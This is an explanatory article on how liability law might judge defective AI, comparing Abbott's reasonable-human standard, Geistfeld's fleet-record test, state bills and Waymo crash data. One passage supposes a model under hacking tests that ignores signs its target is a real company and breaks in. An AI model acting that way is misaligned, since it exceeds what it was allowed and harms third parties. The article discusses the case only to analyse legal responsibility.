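# The benchmark for defective AI in liability law: a reasonable human or a comparable AI system

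## How the law decides that a person or a product fell short

In liability law, the benchmark for defective AI is the person, system or record with which a court compares an artificial intelligence (AI) system to decide whether it fell short. Someone injured by an AI system can usually recover money only by showing that something was wrong with the system or the conduct of its developer, the company that designs and supplies it. The injury alone does not show this, since careful people and well-made machines also cause accidents. The court therefore needs a comparison, and legal scholars disagree about which one. Ryan Abbott starts from what a reasonable human would have done. Mark Geistfeld compares the safety record of a fleet of vehicles with that of human drivers. Mihailis Diamantis proposes the combined record of humans and AI systems doing the same activity. Another candidate is the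 performance of rival AI systems.

All of these proposals build on two older bodies of law, one about careless people and one about dangerous products. Most of the debate concerns the United States, where the details of these laws vary by state.

### Negligence and the reasonable person

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. To decide how much care was reasonable, a jury compares the defendant's conduct with that of the reasonable person, an imagined careful person in the same circumstances. The English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) shows why judges preferred this imagined person to the actual defendant as the standard. Menlove had built a hay rick at the edge of his land, near cottages that Vaughan let to tenants. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire by itself, and people warned Menlove of the danger for five weeks. He had insured his stock,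 and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he answered that "he would chance it". He made a chimney through the hay, but this may only have helped the fire develop. The rick caught fire, and the fire spread through his barn and stables to the cottages and destroyed them.

Menlove's lawyer argued that his client had honestly used his best judgment and should not be liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal replied that a rule based on each man's own judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He said the jury had been right to ask what caution a man of ordinary prudence would have shown.

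The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later explained the rule using the example of a man "born hasty and awkward" who is always having accidents. Heaven may make allowances for him, but his slips trouble his neighbours as much as if he had been careless, so they can require him to meet their standard. Holmes accepted exceptions for a distinct incapacity that everyone can recognise, but not for ordinary clumsiness. Nobody expects a blind man to see, or a very young child to take an adult's precautions. Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a professional racing driver and a teenager with a new licence are held to the same standard on the road.

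Choi describes a shift in modern law from ordinary care, meaning how people usually behave, to reasonable care, meaning how they should behave. The imagined reasonable person therefore differs from the average person, though the older language of "ordinary" prudence can make them seem the same. A whole industry can be careless at once, so a company that does only what its competitors do may still be negligent.

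Average human driving falls well short of reasonable driving. In 2024, crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers killed 11,904 people in the United States, 30 percent of all traffic deaths. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, cites an estimate, based on observing drivers, that distraction played a part in 29 percent of all crashes in 2019. The average human crash rate includes all these crashes, but the law does not treat drunk driving as reasonable. An AI system that only matches the average human record is therefore only as safe as a mixture of careful and reckless drivers.

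Jurors may not keep the two ideas apart, though. In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) ran four experiments on how lay people decide whether conduct is reasonable. Their judgments consistently depended on what they learned about other people's behaviour. They seemed to judge conduct sometimes against the average and sometimes against a more aspirational standard, perhaps depending on the context. Evidence of how human drivers usually perform could therefore sway a jury even when the judge has told it to consider what a careful driver would do.

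### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to say how much care is reasonable comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept an attendant on board. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour in January 1944, after men from a tug readjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

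Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Someone who leaves out a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm times its size. Hand put no numbers on any of the three. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to require an attendant aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

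Suppose that a $200 sensor would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance, over the life of a car, of an accident that costs $5 million. The burden in the formula is $200, and the expected loss is $5 million divided by 10,000, or $500. The sensor costs less than the loss it would prevent, so leaving it out is negligent. A company that sells 100,000 of these cars can spend $20 million on sensors or expect ten accidents that cost $50 million in total. If the sensor cost $600, leaving it out would be reasonable under the formula, even though people would still occasionally be hurt.

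The formula has greatly influenced legal scholars. It may influence juries much less, since the participants in Jaeger's experiments never based their judgments on whether a precaution was worth its cost.

### Defective products

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. American courts developed it for defective products, and the classic example is a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. She had no evidence of a lapse at the bottling plant, and there may not have been one. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, lists the reasons that persuaded courts to make manufacturers pay anyway. Manufacturers are in the best position to test products and prevent accidents, they can spread the cost through insurance or higher prices, and their customers would struggle to prove what went wrong on an assembly line. In 1965 the American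 Law Institute, an association of lawyers, adopted strict liability for defective products in one of its Restatements, which are influential but non-binding summaries of US law.

Even strict liability does not cover every injury involving a product. A manufacturer is not liable merely because its knife is sharp enough to cut someone. The claimant has to show a defect, and courts recognise three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, such as a car that left the factory with a loose camera. A design defect is a flaw that every unit shares, such as driving software that fails to detect pedestrians at night. A warning defect is the lack of an adequate warning about a risk that users would not notice, such as that the system does not work safely in snow.

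In *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?* (2024), Keating explains that the normal unit sets the standard for a manufacturing defect. An exploding bottle falls short of all the bottles that do not explode. This comparison does not work for a design defect, because every unit has the same flaw. Cars that run the same version of a driving system share its code, so a mistake in that code is normally a matter of design, and the court has to compare the system with something else.

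Courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than its ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a safer one was available at a cost smaller than the harm it would have prevented. The claimant usually has to identify that safer, feasible design, which lawyers call a reasonable alternative design. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement made this a firm requirement. Sharkey notes that courts have not widely adopted such a strict rule, although most now use some form of the risk-utility test.

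The two tests can lead to different results for the same vehicle. Keating's example is a sport utility vehicle that rolls over on a paved road. Its high, narrow build makes it less stable than an ordinary sedan, and a buyer who expected the same stability has a good claim under the consumer expectations test. But the same build lets the vehicle drive off-road, so the design may well pass the risk-utility test. Under the 1978 case *Barker v. Lull*, a claimant in California can win under either test. The state's courts have since limited the consumer expectations test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe a product ought to be.

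### Why strict liability for design is often close to negligence

The risk-utility test essentially applies the Hand formula to a design. The car without the $200 sensor is defective for the same reason that leaving the sensor out was negligent: a cheap change would have prevented a larger expected loss. The test helps claimants because they no longer have to show that any engineer or manager behaved badly, but much of the remaining argument, about what else the company could have built and at what price, is the same as in a negligence case.

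How similar the two tests are depends on the state. Under the 1998 Restatement, the court judges a design by the risks that were foreseeable when the company sold the product, and the claimant has to prove that a better design was feasible. Keating regards this as ordinary negligence with a small adjustment, and he objects that the Restatement presented a choice between competing doctrines as a summary of settled law. California's version is stricter. The jury may consider whatever is known by the time of the trial, and the company has to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks. If a hazard was discovered only after the cars were on the road, the company could escape liability under the Restatement and still lose in California.

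### Is software a product or a service?

A claimant can use the rules on defective products only if a product caused the injury. If the defendant supplied a service, the claimant generally has to prove negligence. Geistfeld, who leads an American Law Institute project on liability for AI, explained the difference in *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a 2026 Consumer Finance Monitor podcast. He said product liability is about "the performance of the thing", while negligence is about the conduct of the provider. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, the court examines the chatbot in a product case, but in a negligence case it examines how the company tested the chatbot, whether the company monitored the conversations, and what it knew before the release.

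Courts traditionally distinguished products from services by asking whether the item was tangible. Geistfeld explains that a manufacturer's safety decisions are built into a physical object, so a court can evaluate the object separately from the manufacturer's behaviour. Software did not fit this test well. Berbari and Laws write in *From Code to Courtroom* that for decades courts treated it as a service or as information and dismissed product claims about it. Courts also drew fine distinctions between publications. Sharkey describes a case in which readers of a mushroom encyclopedia became severely ill from mushrooms they had picked. The court rejected their product claim because the book consisted of ideas and expression, although other courts had accepted that aeronautical charts were products.

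In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida applied this distinction to a chatbot. Megan Garcia had sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a fictional character on the Character.AI app. The company argued that the app was a service. The court treated it as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for her claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. Her design claims were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and had its characters imitate human mannerisms. The court also let her negligence claim proceed, on the ground that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were able to control.

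The court decided only whether the suit could go forward. It did not decide whether the app was defective, and it did not need to compare the app with a human companion or another chatbot. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case.

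Geistfeld doubts that a split between content and design can work for AI, because AI models produce only information. If information always counts as a service, no output could make a model a defective product. His project is trying to decide which kinds of information should count as products, and he admits that its advisers received the first attempt "lukewarmly". Sharkey would ask whether a company mass-produces the system, and so exposes many people to the same danger, rather than whether the system is tangible. By that measure, ChatGPT looks like a product, while an AI agent trained on one law firm's files looks more like a service. A 2024 European Union directive defines software as a product, however the supplier delivers it. In the United States, a Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would also classify AI systems as products.

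### The case of the injured pedestrian

Self-driving cars avoid most of this difficulty because their software is part of a machine that is clearly a product. Courts must still decide what to compare the car with. Suppose an automated car hits and injures a pedestrian. An attentive human driver would have stopped in time, and so would a car running a rival developer's system. The developer's lawyer produces the fleet record, the combined safety data of all the cars running the same system, which shows 2 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers average 4, a figure that includes drunk and distracted drivers. The pedestrian's lawyer answers that the rival's fleet has only 1. The two sides agree on these facts but disagree about which of them should decide the case.

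## Judging the act: what would a reasonable human have done?

Juries are most familiar with judging an act against what a reasonable person would have done, such as an attentive driver who would have stopped. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues that courts should apply this standard to AI systems that have become safer than people. He points out that people usually have to pay for accidents only if they were negligent, while the supplier of a machine faces strict liability, which is easier for claimants to prove. A business choosing between a human and a computer that cost the same therefore has a reason to prefer the human. If the computer is safer, this preference leads to more accidents, even though the main purpose of this area of law is to reduce them.

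### Abbott's two steps

Under Abbott's proposal, the developer must first prove that its system is doing a task a person could reasonably do, and that it is safer on average than a person. The court then drops strict liability and judges the machine's act as it would judge a person's in a negligence case. The quality of the design and the type of software no longer matter. As Abbott points out, it makes no difference to an accident victim what the computer was "thinking".

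The developer still pays if the act was negligent, because a computer owns nothing and the threat of a lawsuit would not make it more careful. Abbott considers making the owner pay instead, much as employers pay for their employees' carelessness. He rejects this because owners may be the most likely victims and manufacturers are better able to improve the system.

Abbott uses three crane accidents to show which cases would change. In the first, a human operator carelessly misjudges the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. The operator is liable in negligence, and his employer may be too. In the second, a flawed crane tips over during normal use, and its manufacturer is strictly liable. In the third, a computer runs the crane with nobody aboard, misjudges the drop-off point and drops the frame. Current law treats the third case like the second, since both involve a defective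 product. Abbott would treat it like the first, because the computer was doing the operator's job and made the same mistake. Both rules would apply to a self-driving taxi. Negligence would cover errors by the driving software, because a person could do the driving instead, but engine failures would stay under strict liability, because a person could not replace the engine.

The proof of safety concerns accidents as a whole. Abbott imagines a self-driving system that avoids collisions better than people do overall but is worse at avoiding white cars. Someone hit in a white car would still have to prove negligence, because the system reduces the total number of collisions.

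A good forecast would not protect the developer for long if the cars did badly on the road. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. Suppose Tesla produces evidence that its cars will cause one per 200 million miles, half the human rate. If claimants then show that the cars have caused one per 50 million miles, twice the human rate, Tesla becomes strictly liable again. Abbott considered a softer rule that would protect a company as long as it honestly believed its forecast. He rejected it because companies might then not look hard for evidence that they were wrong.

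### The argument for faster adoption

Abbott's main reason for favouring negligence is that replacing human drivers can save more lives than improving machines. If a human causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion, and each drives 10 billion miles, the human causes 100 deaths and the computer 10, for a total of 110. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, while replacing the human with a second, unimproved computer reduces it to 20. Abbott concludes that at some point it is worth weakening the incentive to perfect the machines if more people will then use them.

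He kept this example in his 2020 book. *The Reasonable Robot Standard* (Conklin, 2020), a largely favourable review, agrees that society should put adoption ahead of improvement. But the advantage of adoption shrinks as humans stop driving. Once computers drive all 20 billion miles, there are no human drivers left to replace, and making the computers ten times safer cuts deaths from 20 to 2. The example also assumes that a change in liability would persuade people to switch, which is harder to show.

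One reason for doubt is that most driving errors would count as design defects, which the law already judges by a standard close to negligence. Abbott's test could even make some claims easier to prove. If an automated car runs a red light, the injured person would only have to show that a reasonable driver would have stopped, and would not need an engineer to explain how the company should have written the software. The summary of *Reasonable Robots*, the third chapter of Abbott's book, presents this simplicity as an advantage. The simplicity helps courts and claimants, but it may not make self-driving cars any cheaper to sell.

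The human standard would help the developer most in accidents that a careful human could not have avoided. Suppose a car has radar that can detect a pedestrian on an unlit road, where no human driver would see her. One night a software error makes the car ignore the radar, and it hits her. A reasonable human would have hit her too, so the car was not negligent, even if an inexpensive fix would have prevented the collision. Under the risk-utility test, she would have a good claim. The human standard is therefore too low in situations where a machine ought to do better than a person. Abbott answers that regulators can set minimum safety standards, and that courts will eventually expect more of computers than of people.

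He also accepts that injured people would find it harder to recover money, but replies that fewer people would be injured, that most people would rather avoid an accident than improve their odds of compensation, and that they can buy insurance. This is a reasonable bargain for someone who does not yet know whether she will be hurt. It is less attractive to the pedestrian on the unlit road, who must pay her own hospital bills under a rule meant to encourage other people to buy safer cars. But she would also have received nothing if a careful human driver had hit her, and few people find that outrageous.

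### What an economic model suggests

*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020; journal version 2022) studies how liability affects the development of safer products. It models a single company that can develop a self-driving car and sell it alongside ordinary cars. The company decides how much to invest in safety, when to launch and what to charge. Under the main rule in the model, it pays a fixed share of the damage from every accident involving its cars, whether or not they were defective. The accident rate of ordinary cars, the average damage and the car prices come from US data.

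Making the company pay a larger share of the damage made the cars safer in the long run but slowed progress at the start, because the company launched later and sold fewer cars, and safety research is less valuable when fewer cars benefit from it. For the first eight years, the cars were safest if the company paid nothing. It took 20 years before they were safest at 29 percent, the largest share at which the company would still develop the car. Even with no liability, the company invested in safety, because buyers who bear the risk themselves will pay less for a dangerous car.

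The 29 percent figure is not a forecast, because Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on the cost of making the cars safer and chose values that guaranteed a cut-off below 100 percent. Their model also includes no competing developers. The slower start is the more useful finding because it follows from the link between sales and the return on safety research.

They then tried a negligence rule, under which the company paid for all the damage until its cars reached a required level of safety, and for none of it after that. This gave the company a reason to reach that level quickly, and a well-chosen level produced greater overall benefits than the best version of the strict rule. The result supports Abbott's first step more than his second, because a company in the model stops paying once its product is safe enough, whereas Abbott would still charge it for every act that falls below the human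 standard.

### When humans are judged by computers

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Abbott keeps the test but calls negligence for AI "the least important part of the torts story". He cares more about what happens to human defendants. Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, he would judge a human driver by what a computer would have done. He called this the reasonable computer standard in 2018 and the reasonable robot standard in the book, though he admits "reasonable AI" would be more accurate.

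Suppose someone driving at 40 miles per hour on dry pavement hits a child who runs into the road 150 feet ahead. The claimant shows that the same model of car stops in about 100 feet when software is driving. If the human driver is held to the software's performance, the driver is liable even if no human could have reacted in time. Abbott considers this standard more objective than the reasonable person standard, because an expert can measure how a computer performs, while a jury has to imagine what a careful person would do.

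People would then be liable for accidents that happened despite their best efforts. Abbott replies that the law has long held clumsy drivers liable in this way, for the reasons Holmes gave, and that good drivers will become clumsy by comparison with computers. People could still drive, but at their own risk and probably with much higher insurance premiums.

The claimant would have to prove that using a computer was practicable. Abbott would therefore keep the human standard in four situations:

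- no suitable computer existed at the time of the accident;
- one existed, but the defendant could not get it;
- it was prohibitively expensive, like a perfectly safe car that costs $1 million;
- there was an overriding reason not to automate, such as a regulation that required a human operator.

Courts could reach similar results without a new standard by deciding that a reasonable person would have let the computer drive. Abbott prefers a reasonable computer standard and uses an example to explain why. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a human in general but only half as safe on ice. A woman driving herself skids on black ice and causes an accident that a careful human could not have avoided. Under the reasonable computer standard, she is not liable, because a computer would probably have crashed too. If the court instead asks whether she should have been driving at all,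 she would be liable because self-driving cars are safer overall, even though her choice to drive made this accident less likely. The court could ask whether she should have taken over only for the icy stretch, but then she would have needed to know in advance where the ice was and how badly the software would handle it.

### When AI is judged by other AI

Abbott would eventually apply the reasonable computer standard to computers too. If a self-driving Audi hit a child, the jury could consider how quickly self-driving Volvos stop. The crash would no longer be excused merely because a person would have done as badly, as it could be under the human standard. However, Abbott would keep judging AI by the human standard until it is widely available and affordable for the task, so that a computer does not face a stricter test than a human defendant.

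He leaves open whether the standard should be the customary technology in the industry, the average or the safest. The choice could decide many cases. Suppose five companies sell self-driving cars that need 90, 100, 120, 120 and 120 feet to stop from the same speed, and one of the slowest hits a child who was 115 feet away. Its maker would not be liable under the customary standard, because the customary car also needs 120 feet. It would be liable under the other two, because the average is 110 feet and the safest car needs only 90. If the child had been 105 feet away, the company would be liable only under the safest-car standard.

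### AI agents and the human standard

Abbott's test also applies outside driving, but it is harder to show that an AI agent handling purchases or paperwork is safer than a person. On the Consumer Finance Monitor podcast in May 2026, Geistfeld suggested a different reason for using a human standard. Many agents, such as those that carry out financial transactions online, exist to save labour rather than to make the world safer. People who deal with them need to know what to expect, so he found it plausible to require the agents to behave as a reasonable person would.

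The court would then not need to find out how the agent reached its decision, just as it does not need to find out how a human defendant reached theirs. If an agent pays a forged invoice that a careful bookkeeper would have queried, the payment itself is the evidence. Geistfeld offered this only as a "first cut". He thinks the inner workings will matter in other cases, and he suspects that some of those will need targeted strict liability rules. He treated the human standard as the least that people could expect from an agent doing human work, whereas Abbott made it a reward for a good safety record.

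The same test could apply to an agent that breaks into a computer system. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills and tells it that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The model ignores signs that its target is a real company and breaks in. A human security tester could also have believed the instructions at first, but a careful one would probably have stopped to check once those signs appeared, so there is a good argument that the model fell below the human standard. Whether the developer's staff were at fault for the configuration error would be a separate question.

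The human standard is harder to apply to wrongs that require intent, as hacking usually does. *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), a bill before the Rhode Island General Assembly, would address this problem by having courts presume that an AI system had a particular state of mind if a human who acted the same way in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer could try to rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

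The bill would have made developers pay for injuries to people other than the system's users if the system did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had a human done it. Developers would have been liable even if they had been careful, but could have escaped liability by proving that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The bill would not have applied if the user, or a company that had modified the system, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. It covered only very large models, such as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million.

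Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, supported the bill in a Rhode Island General Assembly press release, calling it "balanced" and "innovation-friendly". The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) objected that the original developer often has little knowledge of or control over how another company uses its model. In February 2025, a House committee recommended holding the bill for further study, and a Senate committee did the same with its version in March, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025), which lists no later action.

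The sponsors tried again in 2026 with a version of the act that dropped the size threshold and also protected users. In return, it made compliance with the human standard an absolute defence, even against claims under existing law. A developer whose system had behaved like a careful human could have defeated a claim that a safer design was available. This bill appears to have failed too, as *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists a House bill of this description among the session's failures.

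### The injured pedestrian under the human test

The developer in the pedestrian's case has a fleet record of 2 injury crashes per million miles, against 4 for human drivers. That is enough for Abbott's first step if the comparison is with the average driver. Abbott uses the average driver in his detailed rule, but in the summary at the start of his article he requires a system safer than a reasonable person. Since the human figure includes drunk and distracted drivers, careful drivers might have a rate below 2, and the developer would then fail the reasonable-person test.

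If the developer passes the first step, the court turns to the crash itself. An attentive driver would have stopped and the car did not, so the developer pays. Its good record moved the case from strict liability to negligence, but does not excuse the crash. If the developer fails that step, the ordinary rules on defective products apply, and the pedestrian can point to the rival's system as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

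If the pedestrian won under the human test, the developer would have to pay her damages, but the court would not have identified anything wrong with the software. The developer would have to work out for itself what to change, and the next person its cars injured would have to prove negligence again. The rival's better record would not affect the verdict. If the pedestrian had stepped out too late for any human to stop, she would lose even if the rival's car would have stopped in time.

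## Judging the fleet: is the system safer than human drivers overall?

Abbott uses a system's safety record only to choose which rules apply, and then judges the crash itself. Geistfeld argued in a 2017 article that courts should judge the driving by the fleet's safety record, whatever happened in the particular crash. Every car in a fleet runs the same operating system, so in effect a single driver controls them all. When a fully working system causes a crash, it is driving the way it always drives. A change that would have prevented the crash would also alter how every other car behaves, perhaps for the worse.

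### The twice-as-safe test

Geistfeld's argument depends on testing before the cars go on sale. As Pankey (2023) explains in *Where Tech Meets Tort*, a survey of the proposal, Geistfeld thinks adequate testing is enough to show that the operating system is not defectively designed. Under his proposal, the developer has met its duty to design a reasonably safe system if the test data sufficiently show that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles.

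The developer must also warn buyers that a working system will sometimes crash. Geistfeld proposes doing this by disclosing the price of insurance. A fleet drives predictably enough for insurers to calculate an annual premium for all its cars, and the premium rises with the risk. A buyer who sees that one car costs $600 a year to insure and another $1,200 learns more than she would from a page of technical warnings.

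The ordinary risk-utility test has no fixed multiple like this, and a car twice as safe as a human driver could still fail it for lack of a $200 sensor. But the margin helps correct for the impaired drivers included in the human average. Crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers cause about 30 percent of US traffic deaths, so a fleet could have a death rate almost 30 percent below the average and still be no safer than sober drivers. A fleet with half the average rate would be safer than they are.

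A fixed threshold also gives a developer a reason to reach it quickly, as in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model. But once the system meets the threshold, design liability gives the developer little reason to make it safer, although lower insurance premiums would still help sell the cars.

Geistfeld wanted NHTSA to turn both duties into federal rules, because state laws differ and developers cannot tell how much testing is enough. The agency would decide how many miles a system must drive and on which kinds of road. A developer that complied would satisfy the matching duties under most states' liability laws, and the federal rules would override claims in the other states. In 2023, Pankey thought the agency was unlikely to adopt such rules soon.

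### What the developer would still pay for

A good fleet record would not protect the developer from every claim. Pankey quotes Geistfeld's list of the liabilities that would remain:

- strict liability if physical hardware, such as a brake, malfunctions;
- strict liability if a programming error makes the operating system malfunction;
- strict liability, with some qualification, if a hacker causes the malfunction;
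- ordinary product liability for an unreasonably dangerous design, or for inadequate warnings about where and when the car can drive safely;
- negligence if the developer does not give bystanders the same protection as its customers.

The distinction between a programming error and the remaining risk of a working system will probably be hard to draw in practice. If a car hits someone because a line of code mixed up feet and metres, that is clearly an error. But if the car's neural network, which learned from millions of examples, misclassified a person in a grey coat as a shadow, the developer could call this one of the rare mistakes that its testing had already counted. The injured person would need to pay an expert to find out which had happened, an expense that Abbott's human standard avoids.

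### How many miles does proof take?

Deaths are the most important measure of road safety, but they are too rare to settle the matter quickly. The US death rate has stayed at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If the human rate is 1.2, a fleet that is twice as safe has a rate of 0.6. At that rate, one would expect three deaths in 500 million miles, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 percent. A fleet with no deaths therefore needs

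3 ÷ (0.6 per 100 million miles) = 500 million miles

to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least twice as safe. A single death would raise the requirement to about 790 million miles.

No developer is likely to drive that far before launch. Comparing injury crashes instead takes far fewer miles. The robotaxi company Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where it operates. A fleet with no injury crashes would need only about 1.6 million miles to show that its rate was below half of this. This method assumes that a system which prevents injuries will prevent deaths to a similar degree, which could be wrong if the system has a rare fault that appears only at high speed.

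### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than human drivers. They had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

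The improvement varies by type of crash. The table compares the number of crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
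| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Waymo's researchers estimated the human figures from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where the company operates, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. They also adjusted for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police.

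A less obvious decision was to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing it with the crash rate would make the fleet look worse than it is.

Waymo published these methods in peer-reviewed journals, but it has a large stake in the results, so an independent check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, provided one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash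 to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Overall, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent, so it would pass a twice-as-safe test. It had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, which would fail the test. In Austin its rate was 3 percent higher, though on very little driving. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) cautions that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in what people report to the police. For injury crashes alone, the reduction in San Francisco was about 76 percent. A developer with mixed results like these could win or lose depending on which area and which crashes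 the court chose.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its cars also had 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. Empty cars probably explain part of the fall in injuries, but not most of it.

Waymo's figures also combine every version of its software and hardware. Each version is in effect a different driver, not the single driver Geistfeld describes, so a good record over several years is weak evidence about an update released last week. Other companies release little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data but cannot show whether a fleet crashes less often than people do.

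### Which human drivers?

The human figures in both studies include people who were drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues say including them is a fair way to measure how people actually drive, but that a fleet is not safe just because it has fewer crashes than people do. In *The Reasonable Self-Driving Car*, Smith considers two stricter comparisons. The first would require a self-driving car to match a perfect human driver in every manoeuvre, but this would exclude cars that would save lives despite occasional mistakes. The second would require it to match a human working with modern safety technology, but that might leave people supervising machines, a job at which even trained pilots sometimes fail.

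The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models, which suggests that newer cars explain little of its advantage.

A careful driver is harder to use as a statistical benchmark. Waymo simulates how a sober person watching the danger would respond to a particular situation, but nobody can calculate the crash rate of such people without knowing how many miles they drive, and that figure is unknown.

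The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. These principles help determine which cars the government authorises, not who should receive compensation after a crash. Regulators can apply the careful-driver standard to simulations and individual manoeuvres without knowing how often careful drivers crash.

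Another way to raise the standard is to keep the average driver as the benchmark but require a larger improvement. Changing Lanes's *Ten Times Safer* describes a June 2026 proposal by Families for Safe Streets, a group representing people who have lost relatives or suffered serious injuries in traffic crashes. The proposal would require self-driving cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full-scale commercial use. Waymo would fail this test on injury crashes overall, where its rate is between five and six times lower than the human rate, but would pass on serious injuries and deaths, where its rate is about 19 times lower.

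### When a good average hides a bad act

A fleet can reduce the total number of injuries while making the road more dangerous for some people. Suppose human drivers injure six vehicle occupants and two pedestrians per two million miles, and an automated fleet injures one occupant and three pedestrians over the same distance. Total injuries fall by half, but pedestrian injuries rise by 50 percent. Waymo's figures show no such shift, since its injury crashes with pedestrians fell more than its injury crashes overall. The IIHS result for cyclists is inconclusive because it includes only three Waymo crashes.

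Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that existing definitions of safety need to be broadened for cars without human drivers. In his talk *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman lists requirements that lower net risk alone does not satisfy, including that cars should not drive negligently or expose some groups to unfair risk.

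In *AV Safety Claims and More on My Congressional Testimony* (2023), Koopman argues that if an automated car runs a red light, that act alone should support a negligence claim against the manufacturer, as it would against a human driver, without any need to find the flaw in a huge neural network. This is close to Abbott's second step, except that the developer does not first have to prove its system safer than people. A similar argument appears in Autonomous Vehicle International. Human drivers are not allowed to break traffic laws just because they have never had a fatal crash, so a company should not earn that right by halving the number of deaths.

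Geistfeld's 2017 scheme partly addresses both concerns. A developer that protected its passengers at the expense of pedestrians could be liable in negligence for treating them unequally. A car that ran a red light because of a programming error would have malfunctioned, and the developer would be strictly liable. Waymo's robotaxis may have malfunctioned in this sense when they passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that federal regulators investigated and that the company had identified a software problem. If a child had been hurt, Waymo might still have been liable despite the fleet's good record.

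Geistfeld and Koopman disagree more sharply when nobody can find an error. Geistfeld would treat the red-light crash as part of the risk that the fleet record measures, while Koopman would still call it negligent driving. Koopman's position gives developers a reason to fix dangerous behaviour that is too rare to affect the average. Geistfeld's avoids penalising a system for one mistake when it has prevented many others.

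A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows why judging a single act can also be difficult. A child ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school, and a Waymo car hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Teoh and colleagues note that the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

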